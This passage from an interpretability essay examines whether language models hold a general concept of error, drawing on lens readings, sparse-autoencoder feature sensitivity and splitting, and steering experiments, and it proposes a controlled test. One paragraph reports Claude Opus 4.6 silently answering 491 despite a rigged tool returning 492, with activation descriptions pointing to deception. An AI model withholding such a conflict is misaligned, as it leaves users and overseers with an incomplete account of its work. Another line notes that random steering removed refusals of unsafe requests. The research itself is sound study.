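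Other results suggest that models can detect some flaws without using these word directions. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest word directions at every token over a wide range of layers. This reduced performance on multi-step reasoning to near zero but hardly affected the model's judgements of grammatical acceptability on CoLA. However, they kept the directions for words the model was likely to output next, so a direction for the verdict could have survived. In another experiment, they placed a French sentence in a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the activations. The model still detected the change of language.

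### One word, several possible mechanisms

Even if "error" appeared in the lens output for bugs, false sums and false sentences, three separate detectors could be producing it. The lens direction for "error" could combine unrelated signals, as a probe trained on several domains together could. This could easily happen, because a model has to output the same word for an error however it detects it.

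The lens can also respond to discussion of errors, as a mention feature does. In some of the experiments on holding a concept in mind, just mentioning the concept in the prompt put it at the top of the list in most trials.

A word's absence from the lens's list is also weak evidence that the model hasn't represented the concept. The basic lens can only detect concepts that have a single token, and its list doesn't show how the words relate, so "ERROR" doesn't identify which line is wrong. Some lists make no sense to a human reader. In roughly the first third of the layers, the readings are mostly noise, so the lens could miss a misspelling detector in those layers.

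The lens can read the direction of a dictionary feature as well as an activation. For one feature described by Gurnee and colleagues, it gave "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". The feature's strongest examples look like ordinary technical prose, which might suggest the label "technical exposition", but they turned out to include hoaxes and April Fools' papers. Applying the lens to feature 369585 in Gemma 2 9B, which responds to ungrammatical sentences, would show whether its direction promotes general words for error or only words about grammar. This test could use *JLence*, an independent reimplementation of the lens that covers that model.

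### Replications outside Anthropic

An interpretability researcher invited by Anthropic to review the work reproduced some of the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, using a lens built from only 25 passages. The reviewer considers the lens better for suggesting what a model may be representing than for confirming it, and expects it to both miss concepts and raise false alarms. In Qwen, Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean" tended to rank highly after ambiguous sentences. English needs several tokens for this phrase, which shows how much the readings depend on the vocabulary.

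An attempt to use the Jacobian lens on GPT-2 failed. The logit lens beat it at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and at nearly every layer in GPT-2 Medium. The main measure was how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token. Gurnee and colleagues had already found that their lens did worse than the logit lens on this measure in Sonnet 4.5. They don't consider this a defect, because they want the lens to show hidden steps rather than the upcoming output.

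That answers only part of the objection. In GPT-2, the Jacobian lens also did worse at predicting the following five tokens, a task closer to its purpose. A shortage of data probably isn't the reason, because raising the number of passages from 30 to 150 barely changed the result, and ten were enough for a good lens in Sonnet 4.5. The GPT-2 experiment didn't look for hidden intermediate words, so it doesn't test the main claim, but it is a good reason not to assume the lens works in very small models.

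### Descriptions in full sentences

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained natural language autoencoders, in which one model describes an activation in ordinary prose and another rebuilds the activation from that description. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a calculation tool that the testers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model answered 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions referred to deception and incorrectness only at the token where the model gave its answer.

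This is some kind of judgement of error, but it is about a correct sum, and the actual error was in the report of the tool's output. The descriptions also often contain invented details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust a claim more when it recurs over several tokens, which this one did not.

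## What firing patterns and steering can show about a single concept of error

When someone argues from a single feature that a model has a general concept of error, the argument usually has four steps:

1. The feature fires on errors.
2. It fires on errors of many kinds.
3. Changing it changes how the model behaves.
4. Therefore the model has one concept of error, which this feature represents.

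Ronge and colleagues hold features to a similar standard, which they take from Freiesleben. A part of a model represents a concept if it is active when the input contains an instance of the concept and manipulating it changes the concept's role in the output. In Freiesleben's example, a part represents addition if it is active every time the model adds and removing it stops the model from doing sums it could do before. No published error feature, including 1M/1013764, comes close to meeting this standard.

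### Specificity and sensitivity

The claim that a feature fires on errors can fail on specificity, if the feature also fires where nothing is wrong, or on sensitivity, if it misses real errors.

Suppose a test contains 100 bugs, 100 false sums, 100 false sentences and a correct version of each. A feature fires on 80 of the bugs, 4 of the false sums, 1 of the false sentences and 5 of the correct texts. Of its 90 activations, 85 are on errors, so its specificity is 94%. Its sensitivity is 80% for bugs but only 28% for all errors.

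In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured a feature's sensitivity without relying on a label. They collected 15 passages that activate the feature, had GPT-4.1-mini write ten new passages like them, and counted how many of those activated it. For a watermelon feature, the new passages might include a sorbet recipe and a report on an eating contest.

They applied this to a dictionary of about 1 million features for Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 fired on at most half of the new passages, and 23 fired on at most a fifth. These failures don't seem to be due to poor imitations. In a blind comparison, human judges rated 79% of the passages that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of the passages that did activate it.

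Most features that look interpretable fire fairly reliably on texts like their own examples, and about 6% do not. This reliability is not enough to show that a feature represents a single concept of error. Given the strongest examples for the code error feature, GPT-4.1-mini would write more code that crashes, so the feature could get a perfect sensitivity score without firing on a single false sum. To test whether a feature covers many kinds of error, researchers have to choose the kinds themselves and measure sensitivity separately for each.

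The results may also be too favourable to error features. Tian and colleagues excluded features with fewer than 15 examples in 2 million tokens, and features that often stopped firing when they cut the passages to about 20 tokens. They would probably have excluded a feature that compares a variable name with a definition 30 lines earlier.

Larger dictionaries had lower sensitivity, averaging 0.85 to 0.87 with about 1 million features, compared with 0.92 to 0.94 with about 65,000. One known cause of low sensitivity is absorption, in which a general feature stays off because a more specific one fires in its place. For example, a "math" feature may not fire on algebra if the dictionary also has an "algebra" feature, since using one feature instead of two lowers the sparsity penalty. A general error feature could fail to fire on misspelt variables for the same reason. That would be an effect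 of the dictionary, and the model could still be using a shared error signal.

### One feature or several

Absorption is closely related to feature splitting, which turned one San Francisco feature into eleven in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) explains why the sparsity penalty can encourage splitting. If a network represents three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary might have six features, one for each colour and each shape, and would need two of them to describe a blue square. A larger dictionary might have nine features, one for each combination, and would need only one.

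The same could happen with errors. Suppose the model represents a bug as the sum of two directions at right angles, "flaw" and "code", each of length 1. Likewise, suppose it represents an incorrect calculation as "flaw" plus "arithmetic", and a false sentence as "flaw" plus "prose". A dictionary with four entries can have one feature for each direction. A bug then activates two features at strength 1, and the sparsity penalty is 2λ.

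A dictionary with six entries can have one feature for each of the three domains and another for flaws in that domain. The "flawed code" feature points along the diagonal between "flaw" and "code", so it can rebuild the activation for a bug by itself at strength √2, which reduces the penalty to 1.41λ. Training would favour this dictionary with three error features, even though the model has a single "flaw" direction.

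The number of error features found therefore depends partly on the dictionary. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size is correct, and recommend trying several for each task. They also found that small dictionaries miss some content altogether. For GPT-2 Small, a dictionary with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", while a dictionary with 768 had nothing similar. A search for a general error feature could fail because the dictionary is too small to include it or large enough to have split it.

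Another of their methods could help find what split features have in common. They trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions of an existing dictionary's features, to break each direction into simpler parts. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, Germany and a few other things, including words that start with E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time.

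If researchers split features for bugs, false sums and ungrammatical sentences into parts in this way, a part common to all three would be evidence for a shared signal. Finding no common part would be weaker evidence against a shared signal, because the parts explained only about 55% of the variance in the directions.

Even a common part may not be necessary, since different directions can serve the same function. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) studies a model that adds and subtracts numbers given as text or as images. The model's internal representation of the result behaves the same way in all four tasks, but copying it directly from one task to another reproduces only 45.5% of its effect on average. The model seems to use the same kind of representation in each task, but in partly different coordinates.

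*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) describes a closer kind of sharing. When a model got a sum wrong in ordinary symbols, the researchers copied in the activations of about 50 neurons per layer from a matching problem written in words or code. This corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions, while copying the activations of the same number of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none. Researchers could run a similar test for errors by copying the activity that a bug produces into a run on a correct sum and checking whether the model then treats the sum as wrong.

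### Features that look alike

Two features can fire on the same text and make the same words more likely, yet affect the model's answer differently. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, asked one of Anthropic's models for the colour of grass. Two transcoder features fired on the word "green", promoted similar words, and had similar examples of text that activated them most strongly. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other changed nothing.

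The two features had different effects because they feed different later features. The effective one connects to features for naming colours, including one that makes the model say "green". The second connects to features for the numerical colour codes used in web pages. When the researchers asked for the code for green instead, suppressing the second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

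Goel and colleagues then tested how well a reader could predict such differences. They assembled ten groups of three to five similar features, in each of which only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt, and had Claude Opus 4.7 rank the candidates. A score of 0 means it always put the right feature first, and guessing would give 0.5 on average. With only the strongest examples, it scored 0.457, barely better than guessing. Adding the words each feature promotes and its downstream connections improved the score to 0.355. Goel and colleagues call this work preliminary, and ten groups is a small sample.

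Testing an error feature on one prompt is not enough to show what it affects. Suppressing the feature might not change the model's answer to "Does this function have a bug?" but still change its prediction of what the interpreter will print. A feature that matters in code might also be active in prose without affecting anything there.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, draw a related distinction between input features, which respond to particular tokens, and output features, which make particular tokens more likely. In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, features rarely did both. A feature that fires on "primary" had little effect until the researchers amplified it heavily. The model then kept repeating "school", as if the previous word had been "primary".

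A feature chosen because it fires on bugs may thus be a poor way to change what the model does about bugs, and a feature that makes the model write "error" may not detect anything. However, the score that Arad and colleagues use for input features measures how closely the tokens that activate a feature match the tokens it promotes. A real error detector would fire on tokens as different as `rihgt` and 13, so it would score badly however well it detected errors.

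### How fragile steering is

Ronge and colleagues reproduced the basic steering effect in Llama 3.1 8B. The model normally completed "My favorite drink is" with a margarita, but with coffee when they turned up a coffee feature. Turning the feature down removed coffee from a sentence about Swedish breakfasts.

The effect of steering depended heavily on the layer and strength used. Steering worked best in the middle layers, tended to produce chaotic text in early layers, and did little in late ones. At strength 1, a tennis feature changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and tennis appeared only at strength 2. A feature about coffee and health produced coffee at strength 5 but tea at 6 and 8, and the grammar began to break down at 8. Firing also depended on context. A feature labelled as being about wine and coffee did not fire on "coffee" alone, but it did fire on "cup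 of poison".

These are individual examples, and the model chose its words partly at random, so the switch to soccer could be chance. They still show how easily a researcher who tries many layers and strengths could find a combination whose output fits the label. An experiment on errors should choose the layer and strength using one set of examples and report the results on another.

According to *Look Before You Steer* (2026), steering a feature that has many others pointing in similar directions also moves those other features. In the example with six features, the directions for flawed code and false sums have a cosine of 0.5, so raising the flawed-code feature by 4 also moves the activation by 2 along the direction for false sums. The model might then find mistakes in correct sums, even though the flawed-code feature never fires on sums. Steering can therefore reveal a shared part that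 firing patterns don't show, but it doesn't show that the feature itself is general.

### Removing errors or removing minus signs

A direction can seem to represent error because it controls something that happens to be wrong, such as a minus sign. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) studied maths solutions in which the model's only mistake is a wrong sign, such as a minus where a plus belongs. In each of five open models, they found a direction that makes the model write a minus, and subtracted it at the point of the mistake. In Llama 3.3 70B, this changed 21 of 26 wrong minus signs in calculus problems. A random direction of the same size changed only 1 of 923 signs across all the models.

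The team also tested the direction on correct solutions. In Llama, subtracting the direction changed all 24 correct minus signs in the calculus problems and 131 of 138 in the matrix problems, but none of the 72 correct plus signs in the matrix problems. The direction represents "minus", whether or not a minus is right. Without this test, it would have looked like a cause of errors.

Any claim to have steered a model towards correctness needs a check of how many correct outputs the steering breaks. Steering with Tahimic and Cheng's direction for correct code repaired 4.04% of the failing programs but broke 14.66% of the working ones.

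Agarwal and colleagues found the opposite problem in Microsoft's Phi-4. They could locate the decision about the sign at least as clearly as in the other models, but the subtraction changed only 10 of 281 wrong minus signs. They attribute this to about 15 layers that all push towards the same sign, so that changing a few is not enough. A failed steering attempt is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't use a signal.

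### Reading out a hazard without correcting the answer

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested whether information a probe can read is enough to correct a model's mistakes. They gave Qwen 2.5 7B 400 short patient cases, of which 144 involved a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. Based on a keyword search of its answers, the model recognised 65 of the hazards (45%). A linear probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982.

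The team then trained a sparse dictionary and found 3,695 features associated with hazards. They clamped the top 20 to their average level from cases where the model had recognised the hazard. This corrected none of the 79 missed hazards, and doubling the level made no difference.

The most successful method steered the model along the direction from the average activation for missed hazards to the average for recognised ones. At high strength, it corrected 19 of the 79 misses (24%) but turned 4 of the 65 successes into failures. At a tenth of that strength, it did no better than a random direction.

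The gap between what the probe could detect and what the model wrote is probably smaller than these figures, because the keyword search missed some answers that recommended urgent action in different words. A better search raised the model's measured success rate from 45% to 73%.

The probe's task may also have been easy. A doctor wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages from patients. A probe that only distinguished invented cases from real messages would score about 0.83.

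The complete failure of the dictionary features is also hard to interpret. The team trained the dictionary on only about 63,000 tokens, and an average of 1,455 features were active per token, compared with fewer than 300 in the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. Setting 20 of so many features to ordinary levels may have been too small a change to matter.

The probe's 0.982 reflects how well it detects danger to the patient, not whether the model's answer is wrong. The direction from missed to recognised hazards is closer to a signal of the model's own errors. It separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.814, though apparently on the same cases that the team had used to calculate it, which would inflate the score. Moving the activations along this direction still left three quarters of the mistakes uncorrected, so a developer who can detect an error from the activations can't assume that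 steering will fix it.

### The case for steering as evidence

Defenders of steering can reply that a change matching a feature's label is still causal evidence. *Representation in large language models* (2025) makes the philosophical case that if changing an internal state changes the related behaviour, researchers have good reason to think the state helps to produce that behaviour. Its example is a network that predicts moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could read the positions of the pieces from the network's activations, and when they altered the activations so that a piece changed sides, the predicted moves changed too.

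The same argument applies to feature 1M/1013764. Clamping it in either direction changed how the model handled bugs, whereas an arbitrary intervention of the same size would be more likely to produce nonsense or an unrelated change.

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) provides more systematic evidence from features at ordinary strengths. Liu and Deng selected features in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B whose directions promote a group of related words. They set each feature to zero in a text where it was active and measured how much the score of its top word changed. The score changed more than it did for a comparable feature without such a group of words in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer.

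Some failures of steering may also come from choosing the wrong features. When Arad and colleagues left out features that had little effect on the output, steering with the rest worked two to three times as well.

These results are good evidence that many features affect the output in the way their directions predict, but they don't establish what the features represent. Liu and Deng measured the effect on a word that each direction already promotes, which doesn't show that a feature carries a concept such as error. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) makes the general point that researchers can establish a representation's causal effect without resolving its meaning.

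A steering result that matches a label supports that label only if rival labels predict a different result. In the minus-sign study, "this direction causes errors" and "this direction causes minus signs" both predict that subtracting the direction will remove wrong minus signs. Only the correct solutions could distinguish the two labels, because there the second predicts that correct minus signs will disappear too.

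### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have followed one feature through all the steps of the argument. Such an experiment would need an open model with public dictionaries, such as Gemma 2 9B. The researchers would choose an error feature using code alone, so that arithmetic and prose remain a fair test of whether it generalizes. Because of feature splitting, they should repeat the experiment with dictionaries of several sizes.

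The test items would be matched pairs of flawed and correct texts, such as an `add` function that subtracts and one that adds, "7 + 5 = 13" and "7 + 5 = 12", or sentences that put the Eiffel Tower in Rome and in Paris. The researchers should keep only pairs in which the unsteered model can spot the flaw. They should also include surprising but true statements and correct texts that discuss mistakes. With 200 pairs in each domain, a rise from 10% to 20% in the share of correct items that the model treats as flawed would be nearly three standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance.

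After measuring where the feature fires, the researchers would steer it in both directions. On the correct items, they would raise it to its typical level on an obvious bug, then to twice that level. On the flawed items, they would lower it to its usual level on correct text.

Setting a feature to zero has no effect where it is already inactive, so for arithmetic and prose researchers would also have to change the model's activation directly. They could measure the activation's component along the feature's direction and set it to the average for correct items in the same domain. In every condition, the model would have to either repair the item or leave it unchanged.

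In steering experiments, the controls matter as much as the error feature, because strong steering could itself register as a mistake, whatever the feature represents. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) disturbed a model's activations during one sentence, either by adding random noise or by setting some of the values to zero. They then asked the model which sentence had been disturbed. All eight models they tested could find it, often with perfect accuracy. The team did not ask whether the sentence contained an error, but a model might well answer "yes" to that too.

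The effect of random steering varies between studies. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), steering with a random feature almost eliminated the models' refusals, even of unsafe requests. In *Angular Steering* (2025), steering with random directions had little or no effect in five of six models. The experiment therefore needs its own control, using random features in the same model and at the same strength.

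These random features should also disturb the model about as much as the error feature does. Two suitable measures, from *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026), are how consistent a feature's effect is across texts and how many other features it disturbs. Duan could partly predict both before steering from properties such as how crowded the feature's neighbourhood is, but the best predictors differed between models.

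A mention feature would be another control, because it might make the model talk about mistakes without changing its repairs. The last control would be a separate direction for each domain, calculated from the difference between flawed and correct items. If even the prose direction can't change how the model repairs prose, the error feature's failure to do so is uninformative.

The table shows what each hypothesis predicts.

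| What the feature represents | Where it fires | Raising it on correct items | Lowering it on flawed items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors of every kind | Flaws in all three domains | The model "repairs" correct items in all three | The model leaves flaws in all three |
| Flaws in code only | Flaws in code | Needless repairs in code only | Missed repairs in code only |
| A shared error signal mixed with a code signal | Mostly flaws in code | Many needless repairs in code, some elsewhere | Many missed repairs in code, some elsewhere |
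| Talk about mistakes | Words about mistakes, with or without a flaw | More talk about mistakes, same repairs | Less talk about mistakes, same repairs |
| Nothing related to errors | No consistent link to flaws | Same as random features | Same as random features |

The mixed case is the easiest to misread. A researcher who looked only at firing would conclude that the feature is specific to code, while one who looked only at steering might conclude that it represents errors in general. The mixed case could also explain failed transfer between tasks.

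A result that matched the first row would still leave one alternative explanation, which is that three separate detectors all feed a later feature that makes the model start a repair. Changing that later feature would affect all three domains. To test this, the researchers could change the feature only at the flawed token (the 13 in "7 + 5 = 13", for example) and not while the model writes its answer. A feature that marks the error should be active at that token, and lowering it there should make the model more likely to leave the error uncorrected. A feature that only starts the repair should be inactive until the model begins to answer.
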